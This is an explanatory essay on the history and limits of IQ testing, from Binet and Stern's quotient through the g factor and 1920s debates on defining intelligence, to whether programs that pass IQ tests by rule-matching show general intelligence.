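# Measuring general intelligence in AI systems: IQ tests, Stern's adaptability definition and their limits

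## What an IQ test measures in people

General intelligence is the broad mental ability people use to reason, learn and solve many kinds of problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it since the early twentieth century, mostly with IQ (intelligence quotient) tests. An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age, on a scale where 100 is the average. People now give the same tests to AI systems and publish the results as IQs. Whether such a score means anything for a machine depends on what makes it meaningful for a person, which is how psychologists build and score the tests and what they have found out about people who score high or low.

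### Age-graded tasks and mental age

In 1904 Paris required its public schools to identify, by individual examination, the pupils who were too far behind for ordinary teaching. There was no agreed method for doing this, so the psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon devised one. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) complained that doctors listened at length to the parents and scarcely looked at the child, and that some parents had reason to distort the truth. He proposed a series of short tasks in rising order of difficulty, at least ten of them in twenty minutes. He wanted the tasks to test mainly judgment, which he also described as "the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances", and not schooling, so they required no reading or writing. He was less impressed by memory, and was then observing a girl whose memory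 far exceeded his own but whom he still classed as an imbecile, a clinical term at the time.

The 1911 version of the scale, which reached American readers as Binet and Simon (1915), *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children*, assigns each task to the age at which ordinary children pass it. A three-year-old points to nose, eyes and mouth and repeats two digits. A six-year-old copies a diamond and counts thirteen pennies, and a ten-year-old criticises absurd statements. The same picture can be used at several ages, because three-year-olds only name the things in it ("a man, a woman, a bench"), seven-year-olds describe it and fifteen-year-olds interpret it. Binet and Simon wrote that if they had to keep a single test, they would keep that one. To match tasks to ages, they examined ten average pupils at each age from three to six and fifteen at each age from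 seven to twelve, 130 children in all. These children were their norm group, the sample of people whose results determine what a raw test score means.

A child's mental age is the level the child reaches on this ladder. An eight-year-old who passes the tests that six-year-olds usually pass, and none beyond them, has a mental age of six. Binet wrote that the scale ranks children and that a ranking was enough for practical purposes. He did not think he was measuring intelligence the way one measures a length.

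### Stern's quotient

A mental age says little until someone compares it with the child's real age. Binet subtracted one from the other. William Stern, the German psychologist who invented the intelligence quotient, divided instead:

IQ = mental age ÷ chronological age

A six-year-old with a mental age of four and a twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten are both two years behind, but the younger child lacks a third of the development usual for the age and the older child only a sixth. Dividing mental age by actual age reflects this, giving 4/6, or 0.67, for the younger child and 10/12, or 0.83, for the older. American psychologists multiplied the quotient by 100 to remove the decimals, which gives IQs of 67 and 83. *William Stern* (Kovacs and Pléh, 2023) explains that the ratio indicated a child's standing among peers better than the difference between the two ages did, because the ratio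 does not depend on how old the child is.

Stern soon had to defend the idea against W. Peters, who pointed out that the average IQ is the same at every age because the people who build the scale move tasks up or down it until the average mental age of each year group equals its real age. Stern conceded this in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* (1925). Whether one child keeps the same IQ from year to year is a separate question, which only repeated testing of the same children can settle. American testers had already done this by then. In about half of the retests the score moved by less than five points, and the chance of a shift as large as fifteen points was about one in twenty.

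### The modern score

The quotient does not work for adults, because performance on these tasks levels off in adolescence while age keeps increasing. The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), gave the mental age of the average American adult as about fourteen. An average forty-year-old would therefore have an IQ of 35.

Modern tests have kept the name and dropped the division. They compare a person's raw score (roughly, the number of right answers) with the scores of a norm group of the same age:

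IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − norm mean) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the norm group's scores spread around their mean. Suppose someone gets 30 items right on a test where the norm group's mean is 24 and its standard deviation is 4. That score is 6 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, above the mean, so the person's IQ is 100 + 1.5 × 15 = 122.5. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 93% of the norm group did worse. Roughly two people in three have IQs between 85 and 115, and about one in fifty has an IQ above 130.

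If the same person is compared with a norm group whose mean is 28, the same 30 right answers give an IQ of 107.5, though nothing about the person has changed. Similar shifts happen in practice. In many populations, raw scores have risen by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade since the early twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so people who take a test with old norms today get higher IQs than they would with current norms.

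The scale also has no zero, so an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned that readers may be tempted by the numbers to think of the test as a ruler. He observed that length can be isolated in soldiers and bricks alike. An IQ, however, only describes how a person scored relative to other people.

### What the questions look like

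Four sorts of question turn up again and again.

- **Vocabulary.** The examiner gives a word and the test-taker defines it. Lewis Terman (1916), in *The Measurement of Intelligence*, the standard American revision of Binet's scale, expected 20 definitions at the eight-year level, which he took to indicate a vocabulary of 3,600 words, and 75 definitions from a "superior adult", for 13,500 words.
- **Number series.** What comes after 2, 5, 11, 23? Each number is twice the one before plus one, so the answer is 47.
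- **Analogies.** Glove is to hand as sock is to what?
- **Raven's matrices.** The test-taker sees a grid of abstract figures, often three by three, with the last cell empty, and picks the missing figure from a set of options. Say that each figure gains a line from left to right and its shading darkens from top to bottom. The missing one must then have the most lines and the darkest shading. Apart from the instructions, no language is involved.

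The IQ tests widely used in schools and clinics combine many such subtests with others for things like memory span and speed. The single IQ score is a weighted sum of the subtest scores.

### The g factor

Psychologists add up scores on tasks as different as vocabulary and matrices because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, described this pattern in 1904, first in school marks. In a large and varied sample, nearly all mental tests correlate positively. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means that a person's standing on one test gives no hint of their standing on the other, and 1 means that one standing determines the other exactly.

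Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on one general factor, g, and on some specific ability of its own. In its simplest form:

score on test *i* = *aᵢ* × g + *sᵢ*

Here *aᵢ*, the loading, is the weight of g in that test, and *sᵢ* is the part specific to that test. If all the scores and g are on a common scale, and the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.56. Statisticians start with a table of observed correlations and find the loadings that best reproduce it. Boring explained that a battery measures g better than any single test because the specific abilities, being unrelated, largely cancel out in the total score, while the common factor adds up.

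The word "factor" can mislead, because g describes how far scores on different tests rise and fall together across a population. Psychologists derive it from differences between people, so they cannot compute it from one person's answers. They still disagree about what lies behind it. Kovacs and Pléh describe one camp that sees g as a real general ability used in every subtest, and another that sees the total score as what it technically is, an average of several abilities. The correlations alone cannot show which camp is right. Stern also warned that a tester who keeps only the four or five tests that correlate best may end up with "only a very restricted portion of the field of intelligence".

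Raymond Cattell, a British-American psychologist, proposed in 1941 to split general ability in two. Fluid ability is reasoning about unfamiliar problems; crystallised ability is the use of knowledge and skills already learned. Matrices lean on fluid ability and vocabulary on crystallised. They age differently: fluid ability tends to decline over adult life, while crystallised ability holds up much better. (Both survive in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll or CHC theory, the hierarchy of abilities behind many current batteries.)

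No test cleanly separates intelligence from prior learning. Binet meant to leave schooling out, but by 1911 his test required nine-year-olds to name the months and give change from twenty sous. Puzzles chosen to be unfamiliar become familiar with practice. Stern argued that a fixed set of tasks cannot exclude previous knowledge and coaching. He called this the basic deficiency of every standard scale and admitted that he had never understood how the Americans got round it.

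A vocabulary question can be evidence of more than vocabulary. Children who grow up in similar homes and schools meet much the same words, so if one of them has learned far more than the rest, a likely reason is that the child works out meanings more quickly. This inference is weaker when the children's backgrounds differ.

### What a score predicts

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. No single check establishes it, so the case for IQ tests rests on several findings together. Children's raw scores rise with age, different tests rank people in roughly the same order, most people keep their rank when retested, and the scores predict outcomes outside the test.

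*Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* describes the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study, as largely a test of general mental ability. The paper reports correlations of 0.18 to 0.32 between scores on the exam's sections and first-year grades in psychology.

The correlation between g and job performance is more contested. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* gives the current estimate for overall job performance as 0.24 in the raw data and 0.31 after statistical correction. Personnel psychologists had long used a corrected figure of 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter.

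Much of the gap comes from the correction. Noise in performance ratings lowers the correlation, and so does range restriction. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* illustrates range restriction with college students, who differ less in intelligence than the whole population does, so intelligence appears to matter less among them than it really does. The same happens with employees if the employer has already rejected the low scorers. Researchers therefore adjust the raw figure upwards, but they disagree about how much. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier work had systematically overcorrected, and that the true relationships are "considerably lower than previously thought". Their critics reply that they now correct too little. *Validity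 of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of admissions tests, puts the adjustment that Sackett and colleagues favour at 0 to 30%, and that of their critics at 30% to over 70%. A raw correlation of 0.24 would rise to 0.31 with a 30% increase and to 0.41 with a 70% increase.

On either estimate, g does predict job performance, but loosely. If both measures follow the bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means that a worker with above-average g has about a 60% chance of being an above-average performer, compared with 50% by chance. At the old figure of 0.51, the chance is 67%. Such odds are useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but much less useful for judging any one of them.

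Stern thought that a low IQ could rule out some schools and professions with fair confidence, but that a high one was a poor guide to what a person would go on to do, because interests, will and special talents also matter so much. Californian psychologists had picked 600 children with IQs of 140 or more out of 250,000 as the likely intellectual leaders of the next generation. Stern doubted that the children with the highest scores would become the most creative adults.

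### Why Boring said that intelligence is what the tests test

During the First World War, the United States Army gave intelligence tests to about 1.75 million men. According to History Matters, a teaching archive of American history, the testing gave the young profession of psychology credibility and started a public dispute in which Lippmann attacked the tests in six magazine essays. The finding that the average adult had a mental age of fourteen caused particular alarm.

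Boring's 1923 article belongs to that quarrel, although he noted that he wrote it before Lippmann's latest series appeared. People still quote its sentence "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring meant this as a restriction, though out of context it sounds dismissive or boastful. He thought that the everyday word covers far more than any test does, and that psychologists would have done better to choose a technical term. Since it was too late for that, he argued, they should claim only what they had observed, which was stable differences in test scores and a factor common to them, "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition".

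On this reading, the alarm over adults having an average mental age of fourteen came from confusion about words. One measurable capacity stops growing in adolescence, much as height does a few years later, while skill and knowledge presumably keep growing. Boring compared intelligence to the power of an engine and the special abilities to the machines it drives. The army had competent surgeons who scored low on its tests, and nobody questioned their value.

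Taken as a full definition, the dictum would make every intelligence test automatically valid, and nobody could ask whether a test failed to measure intelligence. Boring avoided this problem by treating the dictum as a starting point and demanding evidence for each extension. He applied the same standard to animal research. An animal that learns a maze shows some special ability and perhaps also the common factor, but he would not call the maze a test of intelligence until correlations had established the connection.

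## Stern's definition of intelligence and the objections of his time

Boring wanted psychologists to start with test scores and widen the meaning of "intelligence" only as the evidence allowed. Eleven years earlier, Stern had started with a definition of what the tests are meant to measure, which he gave on the third page of the 1912 book that introduced the quotient. He thought testing had advanced only once psychologists saw that they had to choose their tests based on some assumption about what intelligence is.

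Other psychologists had each singled out one mental operation when describing intelligence. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, held that intelligence is the power to combine separate impressions into a meaningful whole, and he tested it by having people fill in the missing words and syllables of a prose passage. Ernst Meumann, who founded experimental education in Germany, leaned towards the understanding of abstractions, and Binet, early in his career, towards the adjustment of attention. Stern instead described what all such operations are for. In *The psychological methods of testing intelligence*, Guy Whipple's English translation of his book, Stern (1914) called intelligence "a general capacity of an individual consciously to adjust his thinking to new requirements" and then, more briefly, "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life".

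Writers have quoted this definition in different forms, and some of the differences affect the argument. A 1915 review of the translation, also titled *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence* and signed A. T., merges the two halves and omits the "new requirements". Other writers quote only the second half, which lacks the word "consciously". Heinemann (2023), in *Almost Forgotten Research Contexts*, gives the definition from the German original, with "new tasks" where Whipple has "new problems".

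### The definition clause by clause

In Stern's definition, the word "general" separates intelligence from talent. A gifted violinist may master a new sonata in a week but struggle to fill in a new tax form. Stern called talent a "material" efficiency and intelligence a "formal" one, meaning that a talent belongs to one subject matter, while intelligence is a way of working that carries over from one to another. A. T. complained that these terms were confusing for anyone who did not have Plato's distinction between matter and form in mind. Stern later discussed a disabled draughtsman of around 1800 who had an extraordinary gift for drawing cats and people. Under the definition, that gift is not intelligence. The definition still allows a person to be better at some things than others. As Heinemann reports, Stern wrote in 1928 that intelligence is the overall level of a personality, with crests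 and troughs that differ from person to person.

"Capacity" refers to what a person can do, whether or not they have had occasion to do it. A child can have it with little schooling, and may lack it despite having memorised the textbook. Stern preferred tests to school examinations because examinations check knowledge, while tests could give "an index of the child's inner disposition". But a tester cannot observe capacity directly and has to infer it from performance, which can be poor for other reasons, such as tiredness or a misunderstood instruction.

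The word "consciously" excludes shivering in the cold and the narrowing of the pupil in bright light, although both are adjustments to a changed condition. It also excludes habits that run without attention. The person has to notice that the situation requires a different approach and adopt one deliberately. This is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because an observer sees only the changed behaviour and has to guess whether deliberate thought preceded it.

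In Stern's definition, the person adjusts "his thinking". Stern distinguished intelligence from feeling and will, and even among the mental functions he gave it only "a definitely restricted place". So someone who sees at once what a new job demands, but is too timid or lazy to do it, has not shown a lack of intelligence. Stern also distinguished intelligence from genius. Adjusting means responding to an existing demand, while a person of genius may produce something that no situation demanded. When Terman published a study of high-scoring children under the title *Genetic Studies of Genius*, Stern called the title misleading and said that intelligence tests would never pick out children of genius.

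Finally, the requirements must be "new", which separates intelligence from memory. A pupil who recites that seven times eight is fifty-six is remembering an answer to a familiar question. Working out seven times thirteen takes more than memory if the pupil has never gone beyond seven times twelve, though the pupil still uses remembered facts. Whether a task is new depends on the person as much as on the task. Giving change is new to most young children but routine for one who helps in the family shop, so the same question can require intelligence from one child and only recall from another.

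### Colvin and Pintner on adaptation and learning

In 1921 the editors of the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists what they thought intelligence was and how group tests could best measure it. The contributors to this symposium, which Sternberg (1986) calls a classic, did not agree. According to Spearman (1923), in *The Nature of 'Intelligence' and the Principles of Cognition*, only three of the fourteen were satisfied with a definition in terms of adaptation. Terman defined intelligence in terms of abstract thinking. One contributor who spent much of his working time on intelligence tests wrote that, frankly, he was not very interested in what intelligence is.

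S. S. Colvin of Brown University was one of the three, but in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* he called the phrase about new problems and conditions of life "somewhat too narrow" because it puts too much weight on problems. Many animals learn only by trial and error, and he wanted to call them intelligent too. But he thought that defining intelligence simply as mental adaptability to the environment would be too broad, since ants and bees fit their surroundings by instinct. He proposed defining it as the capacity to learn, so that people and animals are intelligent to the extent that they have learned, or can learn, to fit in with their surroundings.

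Some of these objections do not apply to what Stern wrote. Colvin quoted only the second half of the definition, which leaves out the word that most plainly excludes instinct. If "tasks" is a better translation than "problems", the emphasis on problems comes partly from Whipple's translation. The definition also includes "conditions of life", which covers much that nobody would call a problem. Colvin thought his version was substantially the same as the one he was correcting.

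Stern and Colvin still disagree about learning without insight. Suppose someone presses the buttons of an unfamiliar machine at random until it starts, and after doing this on twenty mornings presses the right one first. Colvin would call this intelligence because the person has learned, whereas Stern would do so only if the person had at some point thought about what they were doing. Colvin could answer that thinking is itself a habit people learn, so it is odd to count thinking as intelligence but not the learning that produces it. But the capacity to learn includes learning by rote, and a definition that counts memorising a list as intelligence loses the distinction Stern wanted between intelligence and memory.

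Colvin's other argument was based on the tests then in use. Vocabulary lists, general information and basic arithmetic call for "little ingenuity". They make sense as intelligence tests only if what people have already learned indicates how well they can learn, which in turn requires that they all had the same chance to learn it. This described testing practice accurately, but it counts against Stern's definition only if we assume that the tests measured the right thing, which was the point in dispute.

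Rudolf Pintner of Ohio State University stayed closer to Stern, describing intelligence in his symposium contribution as the ability to adapt oneself adequately to "relatively new situations in life". The word "relatively" is sensible, because a person would have nothing to work with in a completely unfamiliar situation. Pintner added that adapting well implies ease and speed in breaking old habits and forming new ones, which he traced to how modifiable the nervous system is. But he left out Stern's words "consciously" and "thinking". His definition therefore describes a capacity for getting along well in all sorts of situations, and charm or a steady temper can contribute to that as much as intelligence does.

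### Stockton's types of adaptation

J. Leroy Stockton, who taught at a teachers' college in Santa Barbara, thought psychologists were misunderstanding one another because "adaptation" covers too many different things. In *The Definition of Intelligence in Relation to Modern Methods of Mental Measurement* (1921), he sorted these kinds of adaptation by what controls the change.

| Type of adaptation | Example | Stockton's classification |
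|---|---|---|
| Inorganic | An iron rail expands in the heat | Unintelligent |
| Tropic | A simple organism without a nervous system reacts to light | Unintelligent |
| Reflex and instinctive | Birds of one species build similar nests, with small variations | Mechanically controlled intelligence, unlearned |
| Modified instinctive | The urge to avoid pain permanently overrides the urge to approach a bright stove | Mechanically controlled intelligence, learned |
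| Associative | A chance movement brings satisfaction and comes more surely the next time | Mechanically controlled intelligence, learned |
| Intentional | A person works out what a new situation requires and acts on it | Intentionally controlled intelligence |
| Habitual | A practised act runs without attention | Secondary evidence of earlier intentional intelligence |

Stockton's account of the intentional type nearly explains what Stern's "consciously" might involve. The person concentrates on the possibilities of the situation and holds back the automatic response. They then pick out the significant elements of the present situation and past ones, work out how these are related, and act on the relationship. Stockton admitted that real cases are usually mixtures, with every gradation between the mechanical and the deliberate.

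Colvin and Stern disagreed largely about the associative type. Colvin counted such learning as intelligence, while Stern's wording excludes it. Stockton preferred to keep the word "intelligence" for both types, provided that writers always specify which they mean. That removes the confusion but leaves open which type a tester should look for. Stockton treated the intentional type as the pivotal one and noted that many writers recognised no other.

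His general definition is less helpful. It makes intelligence depend on an inner factor that selects among responses by similarity and whose results are "non-predictable". Unpredictability is an awkward criterion. It is easy to predict that an experienced accountant will almost certainly find the error in an unfamiliar set of books, because she is good at this, and it would be strange to count that predictability against her intelligence.

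Stockton's last category, habit, is more useful. He called habits the "diary" of intentional intelligence because many of them began as solutions that somebody had to think out, even though habits look like the opposite of adaptation. On this view, a test of old knowledge can indicate an ability that the person probably still has. But he acknowledged that an examiner can seldom tell how much of the knowledge came from thought and how much from repetition.

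### Spearman's objection

Spearman objected to the whole approach, arguing that defining intelligence as adaptability to new situations describes what people use it for without describing what it is. A child asked what a chair is likewise answers that it is to sit on. Socrates did better when he defined clay as earth mixed with moisture, without mentioning its uses. If Stern meant only to describe the purpose of intelligence, as perhaps he did, Spearman had no quarrel with him. But he considered it a mistake to present such a description as a psychological account of what the tests measure.

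A definition by function is not always childish. People define a clock as a thing for telling the time, which covers both sundials and wristwatches even though they have no parts in common. Ebbinghaus and Binet had tried to say what intelligence is made of, but by Spearman's own account neither succeeded. Binet named judgment in 1905, then four different powers in 1909. Stern's definition could outlast any particular theory of how the mind works. But Spearman was right that it had a drawback. Knowing what clay consists of lets someone make it, but knowing only that intelligence is for dealing with new situations doesn't tell a test designer which situations to include.

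His other argument concerns the word "general". He wrote that psychologists kept assuming that a person who has a mental power for one subject has it to the same degree for all others. He thought this plainly false, since a strong imagination for chess does not guarantee a strong imagination for music. The same may hold for adaptability. A man who quickly gets used to new machinery may be slow to adjust to a foreign country. If people's adaptability varies widely from one field to another, "general adaptability" can only mean an average, and someone has to specify what is being averaged.

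Spearman pressed this point against people who spoke of all-round ability or of a person's "level". He asked them to imagine measuring the average physical level of England, where the answer would depend on which points the surveyor chose. The choice was harder for mental abilities, because nobody had settled which tests count as different kinds, or whether to weight the kinds equally or by how often people need them. He did not direct this passage at Stern, but Stern's "overall level of a personality" is open to the same question.

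Spearman's own solution was the g factor, which any large and varied set of tests should reveal. Heinemann finds that Stern, despite the polemic, basically accepted a general factor in Spearman's sense, which experiments could determine. But he did not accept that tests could be validated only against one another. In the 1912 book he had argued that such comparisons do not establish what any of the tests indicates, and that the check has to come from outside the experiment.

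### A clerk whose routine changes

A hypothetical clerk in a railway freight office illustrates these differences. He has spent ten years writing a tariff code on each consignment note. He knows three hundred codes by heart, gets through eighty notes an hour and hardly ever makes a mistake. The company then replaces the codes with a charge based on weight, distance and whether the goods can spoil. All three facts are on the note, and the clerk receives a page of instructions. A month later he still tries to use the old codes and gets half the charges wrong.

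By Stern's definition, the clerk's ten good years reveal little about his intelligence, because he faced no new demands for most of that time. The bad month is more informative but not conclusive. He may resent the change or fear losing his post, which are matters of will and feeling, and he has failed in only one field. If he has meanwhile taught himself to repair radios and taken over his sick brother's accounts, his difficulty is limited to that field. If every change in his life defeats him in the same way, the definition supports the conclusion that he is very efficient but not very intelligent.

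Colvin would ask how the clerk learned his three hundred codes. If he learned them in two weeks, that is evidence that he can learn, and his bad month is then hard to explain. Pintner would give more weight to the bad month, because it shows that the clerk cannot break an old habit. Stockton would ask whether the clerk had once worked out the logic of the code system or had learned it by repetition. His eighty correct notes an hour are consistent with both.

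Two of the clerk's colleagues have to learn the same new rule. One, who was always slower and less accurate with the codes, masters it by lunchtime. The other needs three days but never makes an error after that. A test of the old routine would rank the first clerk above both women, while Stern's definition ranks him below them. The definition does not specify whether adapting quickly counts for more than adapting thoroughly, so it gives no way to rank the two women against each other. Pintner's mention of speed would favour the woman who finished by lunchtime. Colvin warned that speed and efficiency of learning go together only imperfectly, and he wanted tests that would give a fair chance to people who think carefully but "ponderously".

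### The quotient and the definition

Stern's own measure is open to a similar complaint. His quotient depends on how far a child gets through a fixed series of tasks, while his definition concerns how people deal with unfamiliar tasks. This mismatch arose partly because Binet had already built the scale when Stern published his definition. The definition therefore could not have guided the choice of tasks, although Stern believed that some idea of intelligence should guide it.

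The method itself also makes it hard to keep the tasks new. To say that a child performs like an average eight-year-old, the tester needs tasks that many eight-year-olds have already done under the same conditions. The tasks therefore have to stay the same from child to child and year to year, so they become known. Stern saw this problem, as his complaint about coaching and previous knowledge shows.

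Stern also wanted the quotient to stay constant as a child grew, which his definition of intelligence does not imply. He explained in 1925 that he had introduced it to find "a kind of intellectual constant", a value characteristic of the individual that holds while actual performance rises with age. A child with a quotient of 1.2 is a fifth ahead of the usual pace. This may be because the child grasps new things quickly, or because a talkative family with many books has made more things familiar. Stern was aware of the second cause, and pointed out in 1916 that working-class children often developed more slowly for lack of stimulation at home and could reach the same level later.

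A single number also leaves out the pattern of successes. In his 1912 book, Stern described two children with the same mental age. One child's passes and failures were scattered over the levels from six to ten years, while the other's all lay between seven and nine. If the children are the same age, they get the same quotient, though the first child's results are far less even. This difference ought to matter for Stern's definition, which calls intelligence general.

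The quotient may still be a useful sign of adaptability, since some of the tasks, such as finding what is absurd in a statement, are new to most children when they are first tested. But the connection needs evidence, and Stern looked for it in the judgment of teachers, who see a child in many situations over months. He had three teachers rate the intelligence of the pupils in one secondary-school class. Their ratings agreed well with one another and were fairly independent of the pupils' class rank, which he took as strong support for using such estimates. The support is modest, because he studied only one class and the teachers could have agreed because the same pupils' good manners impressed them all.

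Stern had warned against careless use of tests from the start. According to Heinemann, he wrote in his 1912 book that a test result provides at best a minimum of initial information about someone otherwise unknown. There he also called New Jersey's compulsory testing of children whom schools suspected of mental retardation a failure. In 1916 he wrote that test results alone could not decide which pupils should move up to higher schools. After his second trip to the United States, he described the spread of testing there as amazing and "at times almost frightening". He added that he had no idea when he introduced the quotient that "I.Q." would become an everyday formula. Stern was objecting to how people used the number, and he continued to regard a high quotient as an important mark of giftedness.

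In 1928 Stern criticized Terman for making the final selection of his gifted children by tests alone. He objected that this focused too one-sidedly on "reactive" intelligence and might miss children who were spontaneous or creative. The scoring could also miss such children. When asked what one should do when hungry, some four-year-olds answered "scream", which Terman's rules marked wrong. Stern held that an answer should count as correct if it is sensible within the child's own reasoning, even if the examiner thinks it wrong.

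By the end of the First World War, Stern had put some of this into practice. He and his colleagues designed a procedure that combined tests with teachers' reports to choose elementary-school pupils who were suited to higher schools. A child who worked slowly but with particular care, thought independently, asked meaningful questions and grasped the essentials could make up for a poor test result.

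## How a program can pass an IQ test without general intelligence

Stern designed his selection procedure for children whose test results understated their ability, but with machines the greater risk is that a score overstates their ability. Most IQ test questions are of a few types, and each type follows a few rules. A programmer who knows the rules can write a program that scores well on the test but can do nothing else.

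### Few families and few rules

A program can continue the series 3, 7, 15, 31 in three steps. It subtracts each number from the next, which gives 4, 8 and 16. It checks whether these differences are all equal or grow by a fixed factor, and finds that they double. It then adds the next difference, 32, to 31, which gives 63. The same steps solve any series whose differences stay the same or grow by a fixed factor, such as 7, 10, 13, 16.

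Answers other than 63 are mathematically defensible. For example, a cubic formula fits the four numbers exactly and gives 59 as the fifth. The answer key has 63 because test writers prefer short, familiar rules, which also makes the program easy to write. Adding a few more checks lets the program handle squares, Fibonacci series (in which each number is the sum of the two before it) and hybrids such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2.

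In *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) found that five types of rule cover almost all of the 48 problems in the advanced version of Raven's matrices, which seem harder to reduce to rules. Yet they described the test as measuring the ability "to adapt one's thinking to a new cognitive problem", which is close to Stern's definition.

| Rule | What happens along a row |
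|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A feature stays the same along the row but changes from one row to the next |
| Quantitative progression | A feature changes in steps, such as one, two and then three black squares |
| Figure addition or subtraction | The first figure plus or minus the second gives the third |
| Distribution of three values | Three values, such as diamond, triangle and square, appear once each |
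| Distribution of two values | An element appears in two of the cells and is missing from the third |

In one of the easier problems, each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square with lines through them. Within a row, the lines are dark in one cell, striped in another and clear in the third, and all run in the same direction. The last row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing figure is a square. Its lines must be dark, because the row already has striped and clear ones, and they must slope like the others in that row.

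Harder problems mostly combine more rules. The number of rules in a problem accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates among the students Carpenter and colleagues tested. They argued that this is because people struggle to keep track of several rules and goals at once. To support this, they taught 45 students a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and found that the students' errors on it correlated at 0.77 with their errors on the matrices.

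Keeping track of intermediate results is difficult for people but very easy for a computer, so part of what makes the matrices a good test for people is missing when a program takes them. Carpenter and colleagues wrote two programs, one of which performed like their median student and the other like one of their best. A program by Lovett and Forbus (2017), which compares images by analogy, later matched the average American adult on the 60-problem standard version.

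A program still has to work out which elements of a picture correspond to each other. A shaded square in one cell may correspond to a shaded triangle or an unshaded square in the next. Number series avoid this difficulty because they are given as text.

### A small program with a nearly average IQ

In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) described a program of about 960 lines of Perl code. It began as a third-year undergraduate project at Monash University in Australia and took up a quarter of a semester.

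The program first searches a question for keywords. If it finds "next", "number" and "sequence", for instance, it treats the question as a number series. It then checks whether the series is arithmetic, geometric, Fibonacci or one of a few other types, and calculates the next term. It also handles some word puzzles, such as finding two letters that complete the first word and begin the second in "wi..nt". One answer is "re", for "wire" and "rent". The program finds such answers by brute force, trying words from a list of about 25,000.

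Sanghi and Dowe report that the program could not yet handle seven other families of question, including pictures, number matrices, letter codes and picking the odd one out. When they could not enter a multiple-choice question, they gave the program the mark it would earn on average by guessing, which was a fifth of a mark for a question with five options. They also had to retype most of the questions in a format the program could read.

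| Test | Program's IQ | Human average as stated |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. IQ Test | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck tests 1 to 4 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck tests 5 to 8 | 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| IQ test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 | 92–108 |

The average of 96 is less impressive than it looks. The program averages about 106 on the eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 78 on the other four. All twelve tests also came from popular books and websites, and none was a battery that a psychologist gives in person.

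The program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and this spread is more revealing than the average. Sanghi and Dowe wrote that the score of a program of average intelligence should ideally not depend on the particular test. Theirs did well on tests that relied on mathematics and logical patterns, and badly on those that required language and general knowledge. A person who scores 108 on one IQ test seldom scores 59 on another, so a few kinds of question can indicate a person's wider ability, but the program's score on number series can't be used to infer its ability at anything else.

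Sanghi and Dowe attribute the program's success partly to the way IQ tests work. The examiner reads out a fixed list of questions with known answers. In the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, now known as the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation and can base each question on the previous answers. A programmer can prepare for a fixed list far more easily than for questions that change with the conversation.

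### The case for giving machines human tests

In 2003, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute proposed that AI researchers should aim to build systems that do well on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability. They called this Psychometric AI, and they included tests of creativity and mechanical ability as well as IQ tests.

Their case was mainly practical. A test gives a definite result, while arguments about what intelligence is tend to go unresolved. A battery of tests also divides a very large goal into parts that engineers can work on. Some questions in a broad battery, such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic, are hard to reduce to a few rules. Their robot, PERI, could assemble coloured blocks into a required design within seconds. They considered it much harder to arrange jumbled pictures into a story,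 and were still working on that.

PERI's builders analysed one subtest at a time and wrote a method for each. A machine built this way might eventually pass every test on the list and still have no method for a new one. Bringsjord and Schimanski accepted the harder goal that the robot should pass validated tests it had never seen, but solving block designs brought it only a little closer to that. In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) preferred batteries of tests to single feats such as making a coffee, partly because test makers can keep the tasks secret from the builders.

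After IBM's Watson computer won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in *A challenge to Watson* (2011) that intelligence researchers construct a new battery of tests for any computer and give it an IQ score. The challenge had two levels. At the first, programmers could give the machine data along with methods for organising it that they had devised after the fact. At the second, they had to supply all the methods before any data, and the machine had to organise the information by itself. The second level is much closer to Stern's definition, because the machine cannot depend on a programmer to adjust to the new requirements.

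Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the Perl program had arguably done so eight years earlier. They agreed that IQ tests were a better measure than quiz shows or chess. But they argued that if a student project could pass some of these tests, passing did not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person.

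Psychologists could choose questions that the program would fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared such a test to a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Programmers would keep improving their programs, and psychologists would have to keep replacing the questions. The test would separate people from the machines of the day without measuring intelligence. Reading distorted letters takes people hardly any thought, for example, and a toy program can complete a series even though that task has a high g loading in people.

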